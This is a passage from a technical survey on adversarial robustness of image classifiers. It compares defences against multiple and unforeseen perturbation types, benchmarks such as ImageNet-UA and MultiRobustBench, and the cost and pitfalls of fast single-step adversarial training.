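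Some attack types are harder to resist than others, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the size of each non-norm attack until the starting model's accuracy against it was between 20% and 60%. This keeps any one type from dominating training, but, as in blind adversarial training, it makes the budgets depend on the model rather than the attacker.

### What union accuracy leaves open

Some newer defences keep several experts inside one network, which gives the attacker an additional target. *Robust CurveMoE* starts with an ℓ1-trained and an ℓ∞-trained model and trains a curved path of intermediate weights between them. It copies a few layers from four points on the path to make four experts, and a small router picks an expert for each image. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, its union accuracy was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for ERMC, which uses a single model from such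 a path.

These figures come from standard AutoAttack tests. Xu Zhang and Ren Wang, who developed the method, also built an ℓ∞ attack that steers the router towards the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert fail, which reduced accuracy to 14.58%. If this attack used the same 8/255 limit as the other tests, the model's true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, below both competitors' reported results. The competitors have no router to attack, but another tailored attack might lower their figures too.

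Standard tests would also have led a developer to choose a worse version. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, allowing more specialised experts raised ordinary ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.96% to 47.53% but lowered accuracy under the router attack from 38.18% to 15.67%.

An attacker can also combine types from the list. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that split the budget between types, keeping each part well within its own limit. One example combines a rotation of up to 15°, a shift of up to 1.5 pixels, and half the usual ℓ∞ change. The table compares the union accuracy of their MAX models with accuracy against these combined attacks.

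| Data | Types | Union accuracy | Accuracy against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 attacks made little difference, as the theory for linear classifiers predicts. Mixing ℓ∞ attacks with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by about 21 points on the digits and 10 on the photographs, or roughly 25% and 15% of the accuracy against each type separately. The attacker gained from this second combination even though the developer had anticipated both types and trained against them at the right sizes.

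Training could also include mixtures of attacks, but there would be many to cover. The 21 attack types that Wang and colleagues used form 210 pairs, and an attacker can divide the budget within each pair in any proportion.

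## Experiments on attack types absent from training

A developer can train only against attacks that somebody has already invented and programmed. To estimate how well a model will resist others, researchers leave some attack types out of training and use them only in the test. Such a test is more informative when the omitted types differ more from those in training. For example, a CIFAR-10 model trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 might be tested on ℓ2 changes of 0.5. An attack that spreads this change evenly moves each colour value by about 2.3 levels, well within the 8 levels allowed in training, whereas an attack that puts it all into one value moves that value by 127 levels.

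*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines this distinction by comparing the perturbation set used in training, called the source (S), with the attacker's set, called the target (T). If T lies inside S, the attack is foreseen, even if it goes by a different name, and the worst-case loss under T can't exceed the worst-case loss under S. The paper calls an attack unforeseen only if T contains all of S and more. In most published tests the two sets partly overlap, so the attack fits neither definition.

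### ImageNet-UA and its calibration

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to test models on attacks they weren't trained on. The 2019 version reserves six attack types for testing: ℓ1 changes, elastic attacks that warp the image, JPEG attacks that alter its compressed form, fog and snow attacks that add simulated weather, and Gabor attacks that add a noise pattern. The attacker uses gradients, as PGD does, but for most of these types it searches over the distortion's settings, such as the brightness of the snowflakes, instead of colour values.

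A fog setting and a warp setting have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues had to calibrate the sizes. They measured difficulty by the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-50 trained against that particular attack. The smallest size they considered is the largest at which the specialist stays within 3 points of 87%, roughly an ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images. The largest is the first size that pushes the specialist below 25% or confuses people. They doubled the size repeatedly between these limits and kept the six sizes at which the specialists' accuracies best matched those for ℓ∞ attacks. A model's score against attack A is

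UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies at those sizes)

If the model's six accuracies add up to 240 and the specialists' add up to 400, the score is 60. The wide range of sizes matters because one ℓ2-trained model seemed to withstand elastic attacks at small sizes but failed at large ones.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet-100. The last column averages the scores for the six reserved types.

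| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against reserved types |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | **42.3** |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | **89.1** | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks by 6.5 points and lowered the score against the reserved types by 4.7. Doubling the ℓ∞ budget as a precaution against unknown attacks may therefore reduce protection against them, as well as clean accuracy.

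Training on ℓ2 changes did better, scoring at most 50.7 against the reserved types. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Models trained on the same attack they were tested against scored above 80, far higher than the best of these models. AugMix, which randomly mixes several edited copies of each training image and uses no attacks, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy.

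### The revised benchmark

Kang and colleagues later expanded the collection to 19 attacks and used eight for the main score, on the full ImageNet dataset. Four of these, the elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor attacks, come from the first version. The others lay wood-like rings over the image (Wood), shift its colours within horizontal bars (Glitch), cover it with coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope) or reduce parts of it to coarse blocks (Pixel). The new score is the average accuracy at the middle of three attack sizes, with no adjustment for specialists.

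People also labelled the images, to test whether the attacks left them recognisable. By majority vote of four raters, they labelled 95.4% of unaltered images correctly and 91.2% of attacked ones. The Glitch attack was the exception, at 80.2%, so some of the models' errors on it may be reasonable.

ResNet-50 models had these accuracies, in percent:

| Test | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | ℓ2 training at 5 |
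|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average of the eight attacks | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Kang and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline for unforeseen attacks, but on these figures its whole advantage comes from JPEG. Without that attack, ℓ∞ training averages 10.4% and ℓ2 training 10.2%. One possible reason is that JPEG coding describes small image patches as sums of wave patterns, which roughly preserves the ℓ2 size of a change but not its ℓ∞ size. Many JPEG attacks may therefore lie inside or near the set of changes covered by ℓ2 training, which would make JPEG the least new attack for that method. JPEG and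 ℓ1 changes also made up a third of the 2019 score, so the earlier lead of ℓ2 training may have a similar cause.

DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest average accuracy of the highlighted models against the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, 27.7%. That figure may be too high. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, DINOv2 had 15.3% accuracy, but two of AutoAttack's component attacks reduced it to 0.0%. The ImageNet-UA attacks use the same kind of search as PGD, so they may also miss errors. A ViT-base, another large network, averaged 25.8% after ℓ∞ adversarial training at 4/255, with 76.8% clean accuracy.

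On CIFAR-10, combining ℓ∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix raised the average from 41.4% to 47.4% and also raised clean accuracy. PixMix blends training photographs with pictures of intricate patterns. Several of the test attacks also lay patterns over the image, so training with PixMix may have helped the model resist them.

### MultiRobustBench and the worst case

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) reported worst-case scores as well as averages. They tested 16 published CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for 180 attacks in total. The types include attacks under the three norms, elastic and JPEG attacks, recolouring, and StAdv, a spatial attack that shifts pixels by small distances. As in the first ImageNet-UA, the score compares each model with specialists, here ResNet-18 networks. It divides the model's accuracy under each attack by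 the specialist's and multiplies by 100.

The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Even the model with the best worst-case score had only about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy against at least one of the 180 attacks. If the specialist had 60% accuracy against that attack, the model would have 2%. Against its worst attack, every model did worse than random guessing among ten classes, which gives 10%.

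The model with the highest average was trained on all three norms, using extra data and perturbations generated by a second network. A model trained only on ℓ2 perturbations, with a million generated images, came close at 65.44. The three-norm model scored 63.54 without its extra data, so the amount of data may matter as much here as the number of attack types. On the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, the three-norm method averaged 51.1% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training.

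Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to defend against. No model scored above 38.48 against elastic attacks or 50.35 against StAdv. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and elastic attacks accounted for the decline. A developer who tracks only the average during training could miss the drop in the worst-case score.

Even 180 attacks are a small sample of what an attacker could try. *Position* (2024) makes a similar point about ImageNet-UA, which uses only eight attacks at three strengths to save computation. It adds that researchers have little theory to predict which other attacks a defence will withstand.

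### Limiting changes by a learned image distance

One response is to train on a much broader perturbation set and hope that future attacks fall inside it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), replaces the norm with LPIPS, a distance meant to reflect how different two images look to people. The computer passes both images through an image network and compares the network's internal signals:

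d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of internal signals for image x, suitably scaled. The training attack searches for the x′ that raises the loss most while keeping d(x, x′) within a budget. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel may change some colour values by 100 levels, far beyond any usual ℓ∞ budget, yet hardly affect the internal signals. The LPIPS limit can therefore allow small shifts and recolourings as well as faint noise. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the changes it allows closely approximate the set of all changes people can't notice.

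On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained this way with an LPIPS budget of 1 had 71.6% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 28.7% against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, 33.3% against ℓ2 attacks of 1, 64.5% against StAdv and 67.5% against recolouring. Its union accuracy over these four attacks was 27.8%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues measured 2.48% for an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on a similar list of attacks with a larger ℓ∞ budget.

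Training did not explicitly include any of the four attack types, but Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS set contains a large portion of them. These results show that training on a broad set protects against narrower sets inside it, but they give much weaker evidence about unanticipated attacks. The broad set is also hard to defend against. The same model had 9.8% accuracy against an LPIPS attack at only half the training budget.

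ImageNet-UA is a stricter test because patterns such as wood rings and polygons are easy to see and so less likely to fall within the limit. On a 100-class subset, PAT averaged 26.2%, ℓ2 training 25.0% and ℓ∞ training 17.5%. Ordinary ℓ2 training thus achieved most of PAT's improvement over ℓ∞ training.

In MultiRobustBench, two models trained on LPIPS attacks had the best worst-case scores, 3.30 and 3.04. LPIPS attacks are also one of the nine test types, which gave these models an advantage. The leaderboard lists them as having seen 11.6% of the attacks, which matches the 20 LPIPS strengths plus unaltered images. The figure therefore apparently excludes attacks of other types that also lie within the LPIPS limit.

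### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues' 2022 method keeps an ordinary source attack but also discourages the model's features from moving much under it. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over inputs:

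V(h, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

If the target T contains the source S, then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The proof is short. Any version of an image in S also belongs to T, so its features can't be far from those of the worst version in T. The loss at the two points can differ by at most ρσ times the distance between their features.

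This bound uses the variation over T, which the developer can't measure because T is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore need an expansion function s, an increasing function with s(0) = 0 that satisfies

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor the training might produce. If such a function exists, reducing variation over the source also reduces the bound for the target, even if the developer doesn't know what s is.

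For linear features and a larger budget in the same norm, the expansion function s is easy to find. For example, doubling the radius doubles every possible movement of the features, so s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists when T adds changes in a different norm, provided the linear extractor doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. If training includes no attack, S contains only the unaltered image and the features' variation under S is always 0, so in general no expansion function exists.

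Nobody has proved that if a deep network's features vary little under the source attack, the one used in training, their variation under an unseen attack is also limited. The features could stay flat within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and change abruptly just beyond it. Dai and colleagues looked for such a limit in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each source attack. When they raised the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255, variation grew by at most a factor of 1.72. When they added ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 to a source attack of ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, the factor was as high as 16.12.

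Even with the smaller factor, 1.72, the bound can be too loose to predict the loss usefully. In these experiments the features are the network's final scores, so σ is 1, and ρ is about 1.4 for the usual loss. If the source variation is 2, the bound allows the loss to rise by about 1.4 × 1.72 × 2 = 4.8, while a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose, and this one is more useful as a reason to try the penalty.

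The training loss adds λ times the source variation to the usual adversarial loss, and PGD finds the two versions of each image whose features lie furthest apart. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Every column to the right of "Training attack" combines the named attack with the training attack, so the target always contains the source.

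| Training | Clean | Training attack | ℓ∞ 12/255 | ℓ2 of 1 | StAdv | Recolouring | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 47.47 | 2.48 |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 48.84 | 12.59 |
| ℓ2 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 34.72 | 0.76 | 66.52 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 40.74 | 34.40 | 67.30 | 11.77 |

The penalty raised accuracy against StAdv by 14 points for the ℓ∞ model and 34 points for the ℓ2 model. The training set does not contain StAdv's spatial changes, so this is evidence that the penalty protects against a new type of attack. The larger ℓ∞ budget is also strictly new to the ℓ∞ model. Recolouring is a weak test, because every image it caused the ℓ∞ models to misclassify was one they already misclassified under the ℓ∞ training attack.

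The ℓ∞ model lost ten points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than 87% of images when the attacker could choose among all the attacks. The ℓ2 model lost only about three points of clean accuracy.

Adding the penalty to PAT helped most at the smaller LPIPS budget of 0.5, where union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and recolouring rose from 2.1% to 24.9%. At a budget of 1, union accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%, although accuracy against the LPIPS attack itself rose from 9.8% to 30.8%. In the ImageNet-UA test on 100 classes, the combination averaged 29.5%, about three points above PAT alone, but its clean accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 75.0% for PAT.

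### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

Both previous methods require the model to classify every input correctly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, lets it reject some instead. The training target for an unaltered image is the correct label. For an altered image, the target moves towards equal probability for every class as the change grows. At the full budget, a ten-class model learns to give each class 10%. After training, the system rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

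Confidence-calibrated training differs from ordinary adversarial training because its target for strongly altered images is no longer the correct answer. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to give a confident, correct answer up to the edge of the perturbation set and gives it no guidance beyond that. Confidence-calibrated training teaches the model to become less certain as images approach the edge, in the hope that it will stay uncertain further out. The developer can set the threshold without guessing about the attacker, using only unaltered images, for example so that the system accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly.

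The method is meant to generalize from ℓ∞ training to stronger attacks, including ones with larger budgets. A larger ℓ∞ set contains all the perturbations allowed in training, so such a test meets Dai and colleagues' definition of an unforeseen attack. The training objective does not guarantee low confidence on perturbations beyond the training budget. An attacker who knows about the confidence threshold will look for an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence, so a fair test has to search for such inputs directly. An attack that only raises the usual loss may stop at a low-confidence wrong answer, which the system would reject.

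As with the abstention theorems, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense overlooks attackers who only want to disrupt the system. ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench count correct answers, so a rejection would lower the score on either.

### Adding attacks after release

A developer can also plan to update the model as unforeseen attacks appear. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender who releases a model trained on one attack, learns of others one at a time, and fine-tunes the model on each. The defender wants some protection against a new attack before the update, a quick update, and little loss of protection against older attacks.

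Their method adds a penalty both to the initial training and to the updates. It measures how far the training attack can move the network's final scores h(x) from their values on the unaltered image:

penalty = λ · max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

C(x) is the perturbation set of the attack in use. This is close to the variation penalty, except that one of the two images is always the unaltered one. The supporting theorem bounds the difference between the losses under any two attacks by a constant times the sum of these average distances for the two attacks, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The bound holds even if neither perturbation set contains the other. But it depends on the distance for the new attack, which the developer can't measure until somebody discovers that attack.

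The main CIFAR-10 experiment first trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ℓ2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks in turn. Before any update, the penalty raised accuracy against StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% and union accuracy over all four attack types from 1.2% to 31.3%. It reduced clean accuracy by less than two points.

The penalty also reduced forgetting. When the next update used only StAdv, accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell by 24 points without the penalty and by 8 with it. These networks are far from the perfect predictor that the online-learning guarantee assumes, and each update weakens their protection against earlier attacks.

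After all four attacks, the results were as follows. "E-AT rule" means choosing one attack per batch according to the model's current error rates.

| Method | Clean | Union of four | Total hours | Hours spent on updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch, MAX | 84.30 | 37.44 | 61.1 | – |
| Retraining from scratch, random type | 86.32 | 30.76 | 13.2 | – |
| Updates with MAX | 83.64 | 36.02 | 26.8 | 18.1 |
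| Updates with E-AT rule | 86.64 | 29.44 | 15.7 | 7.0 |
| Updates with E-AT rule and penalty | 87.62 | 34.92 | 26.9 | 9.7 |

Adding the penalty to the E-AT rule raised union accuracy by 5.5 points. Updates with MAX and no penalty did slightly better in about the same total time. The penalised method has higher clean accuracy, and its later updates are faster because it spends more of its time before release. Faster updates may matter to a defender whose system is under attack while the update runs. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, retraining from scratch gave better results than updating.

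Not all of the later attacks in the sequence were really new. The penalised model already had 72.2% accuracy against recolouring just before its final update, and 72.4% afterwards. StAdv is a better test, and the model gained a lot there. A broader experiment was less encouraging. Dai and colleagues trained models on a single norm and tested them against twelve attacks, including the eight from the revised ImageNet-UA. Different penalties raised union accuracy from about 1% or less to between 4% and 8%, while average accuracy stayed near 50%. The 31.3% on four attacks also came from a penalty twice as strong as its counterpart in this experiment.

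During initial training, penalising the effect of random noise worked about as well as penalising the effect of an attack, but in updates it often lowered union accuracy. With any of these methods, the defender must first notice the new attack and reproduce it well enough to train on it.

*Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (2025) first presented Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, the bandit method described earlier, as a way to fine-tune robust models to cope with unforeseen attacks. That version tested the model's robustness, ran a short warm-up, and then adjusted how often training used each attack. The full version by Wang and colleagues no longer mentions unforeseen attacks in its title, and all 21 attacks in its test also appear in the fine-tuning. Its results therefore measure how well a model learns known attacks.

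The experiments provide some evidence about attack types absent from training. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model averaged 35.9% accuracy against the 18 attacks outside the three norms before fine-tuning, and 50.7% after training on them. Wang and colleagues also added these attacks to training in six groups of three. Accuracy against glitch, kaleidoscope and blur attacks improved clearly only once training included them, while accuracy against snow, Gabor and JPEG attacks hardly depended on which groups were included. A developer may therefore get protection against some new attacks from existing training, but would have to test to find out which.

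In experiments that fine-tuned on one attack at a time, training on norm-limited changes improved accuracy against most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced accuracy against norm-limited changes. This is a reason to keep old attacks in the training mix when adding a new one.

### Architecture, pre-training and fine-tuning

Many developers take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a small one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines how the choice of pre-trained network affects robustness to perturbations not used in fine-tuning. The study combined 40 pre-trained networks, two loss functions and three fine-tuning procedures on six small datasets, for 1,440 configurations. The researchers trained each configuration against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and tested it on five perturbation types, for 7,200 measurements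 in total.

The five types that the study describes as unseen include unaltered images and ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, even though training used the same attack type and budget. The other three are ℓ1 attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Some ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes also fall within the ℓ∞ limit used in training, because a change spread evenly across an image alters each pixel very little.

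Common corruptions are random, with no attacker choosing the worst case, and a model that does better than another on them can do worse under attack. When the distortions in the revised ImageNet-UA had random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 55.2% accuracy and an ℓ∞-trained one 40.6%. When an attacker optimised the settings, accuracy fell to 1.6% and 10.0% respectively. A score that combines corruptions and attacks can therefore favour a model that does well on corruptions such as bad weather but poorly against attackers.

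The main finding is that convolutional networks, which build up their predictions from small local patches, often did best after ordinary supervised pre-training on a large dataset, although recent research has focused more on attention-based networks. The top configuration was a ConvNeXt with 80 to 90 million parameters, fine-tuned in full for 50 passes through the data with the TRADES loss. This loss combines the ordinary loss on unaltered images with a penalty for predictions that change when the images are altered. The model's accuracy averaged about 66% over all datasets and perturbation types.

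The best starting network changed when computation was limited. With only five passes, or with training restricted to the final layer, adversarially trained networks took the top three places. With 50 full passes, the best of them came ninth. It therefore makes sense to start from an adversarially trained network when computing power is scarce, and to try ordinary pre-trained networks as well when there is enough for full fine-tuning.

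Larger networks did better in this study, but in the MultiRobustBench experiments, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally withstood a range of attacks better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The MultiRobustBench networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and faced a much wider set of attacks, including the elastic distortions that caused the most trouble. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will be safer against attacks absent from its training.

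## Experiments on computing cost

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's budget could train a separate model for each plausible budget, test them all and keep the best. Few developers have the computing power for many such runs, because adversarial training computes a new attack for every batch of images.

### Counting passes

The usual unit of computation is the forward-backward pass, which runs forward through the network to compute outputs for a batch, then backward to compute gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per weight update. Each attack step adds roughly one more, so K-step PGD needs about K + 1 passes per update (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Training for Free!*).

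| Training plan | Passes per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| One attack step | 2 |
| Ten-step PGD at one budget | 11 |
| Ten-step PGD, size or type drawn at random for each batch | 11 |
| Worst of three ten-step attacks (MAX) | about 31 |
| Average over three ten-step attacks (AVG) | 33 |
| Five separate ten-step PGD models | 55 in total |

Timings in *Fast is better than free* closely match this count. On one graphics card, an epoch (one run through the training images) took 13.1 seconds with one pass per update, 25.4 seconds with two and 104.9 seconds with eight. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for an update with a ten-step attack at 9 times that of an ordinary update, whereas the count gives 11. One likely reason is that an attack step needs gradients only for the image, so it can skip computing gradients for the weights.

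Drawing an attack's size or type at random adds no computation to a PGD run, and the Threat Conditional Network and E-AT each need only one attack per batch. In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, MAX, which runs every attack, used nearly three times the computation of the rules that run one attack and gained 1.6 to 3.6 points of union accuracy over them. Drawing attack sizes at random takes the same 11 passes as training at 4/255 and gave similar accuracy, but the developer doesn't have to know in advance that 4/255 is a good choice.

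### Free training and fast training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that updates the weights can also give the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost. Their "free" training uses that gradient for the attack:

1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images and run one forward-backward pass.
2. Use the weight gradients to update the network.
3. Use the image gradients to move every value of δ by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, then cut δ back to the budget.
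4. Repeat this on the same batch, m times in all. Then go to the next batch, with the old δ as its starting point.

With a budget of 8 levels, a colour value of 120 becomes 128 if the first gradient points up. If the next two point down, the value drops to 120 and then 112. The image thus undergoes a series of attacks, although the network changes slightly between them. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

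On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 gave a wide network 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.25% and 45.53%. Free training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for PGD training and 780 for ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues also trained an ImageNet model in two days on four graphics cards, while two earlier projects had used 53 and 128 cards.

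*Fast is better than free* replaced the repeated batches with a single attack step from a random start, which takes two passes per update. With a budget of 8 levels, each colour value starts at a random point up to 8 levels from the original, then moves 10 levels in the direction that raises the loss. If it ends up more than 8 levels from the original, the procedure moves it back to the 8-level limit. A value of 120 might start at 115 and move to 125, or start at 123, move to 133 and return to 128.

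Single-step adversarial training brought a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in about 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware to finish its full run. Most of that difference came from half-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using a single step made training about 2.8 times faster. In longer runs, single-step training reached 46.06% in 12 minutes, more than four points below the 50.69% that PGD training reached in 69 minutes.

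On ImageNet, fast adversarial training took 12 hours and free adversarial training took 52 hours. At a perturbation size of 2/255, robust accuracy was 43.4% with fast training and 43.3% with free training. At 4/255, it was 30.2% and 31.1%, respectively.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training had a poor reputation before 2020. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used it on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, and their models became robust to single-step attacks. Some of the models classified altered images better than unaltered ones, because the attack uses the correct label to alter the image and a network can learn to identify the label from the resulting pattern.

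*Fast is better than free* identified a sudden version of this failure and named it catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy against PGD falls to around zero, often within one epoch. The network still resists the single-step attack used in training, so a developer who watched only that attack would think the run had succeeded. The same CIFAR-10 training without the random start ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

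In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded such a collapse at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

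A single step finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Suppose that moving t levels along the gradient's direction raises the loss by 0.3t − 0.03t². The rise is largest at 5 levels, where it is 0.75. A single step of 8 levels overshoots this point and raises the loss by only 0.48. A single step of 12 levels lowers the loss by 0.72 from its value on the unaltered image, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. Training on such images does not target the network's weakness at 5 levels.

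A larger ε makes collapse more likely because a longer step is more likely to leave the region where the loss is nearly linear. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain single-step training worked up to ε = 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger values of ε than plain single-step training.

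*SORA* reports that a collapsed model trained at 8/255 still had high accuracy against single-step attacks of 6/255 but did badly at 2/255, because training had protected it only against a narrow range of attack sizes. This matters when the attack size is unknown, since testing a model only with its training attack and budget could miss a weakness to much smaller changes.

Collapse also makes it riskier to overestimate the attack budget. With PGD training, overestimating lowers clean accuracy somewhat and usually reduces robustness only slightly. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained random-start single-step models at different budgets and attacked them all at 8/255. The model trained at 8/255 had 46.08% robust accuracy, and the one trained at 12/255 had 0.0%. A developer who picks a generous budget as a precaution and a single-step method to save money can end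 up with a model that has no robustness.

### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, so it pushes the network to keep its loss nearly linear around each image. It prevented collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. However, training has to differentiate through a gradient, which made it about three times slower than plain single-step training.

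De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, needs only two passes. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget, then takes a step the size of the budget, and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, a value of 120 can start anywhere from 104 to 136 and end between 96 and 144. Training uses changes up to three times as large as the stated budget, but most of this is random noise, which reduces clean accuracy much less than an attack does. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy with a third of the computation.

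The two papers disagree about why randomness helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start matters only because it shortens the average change. As evidence, they removed the randomness and reduced the step from 8 levels to 7, which gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the random start's 45.60%. But length can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM's changes are longer on average than those of the random-start method, and it avoids collapse where that method fails. The right amount of noise also depends on the step. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

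Neither repair removes the need for tuning or closes the gap to PGD. De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise at 16/255 for a wider network, and N-FGSM fell further behind ten-step PGD as the budget grew. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start training collapse after three epochs while plain single-step training survived. De Jorge and colleagues saw the opposite, with plain training collapsing to 0.08% and random-start training reaching 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 result wasn't repeated with other random seeds, so chance may explain the difference, but a published "safe" budget is not a reliable guide for new data.

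### Newer fast methods

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented about twenty methods and trained them all with the same network, data and number of epochs. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | **50.49** | 7,027 |
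| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 |
| Random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images. LIET, from 2025, is designed to remove the label information that attacks carry into training.

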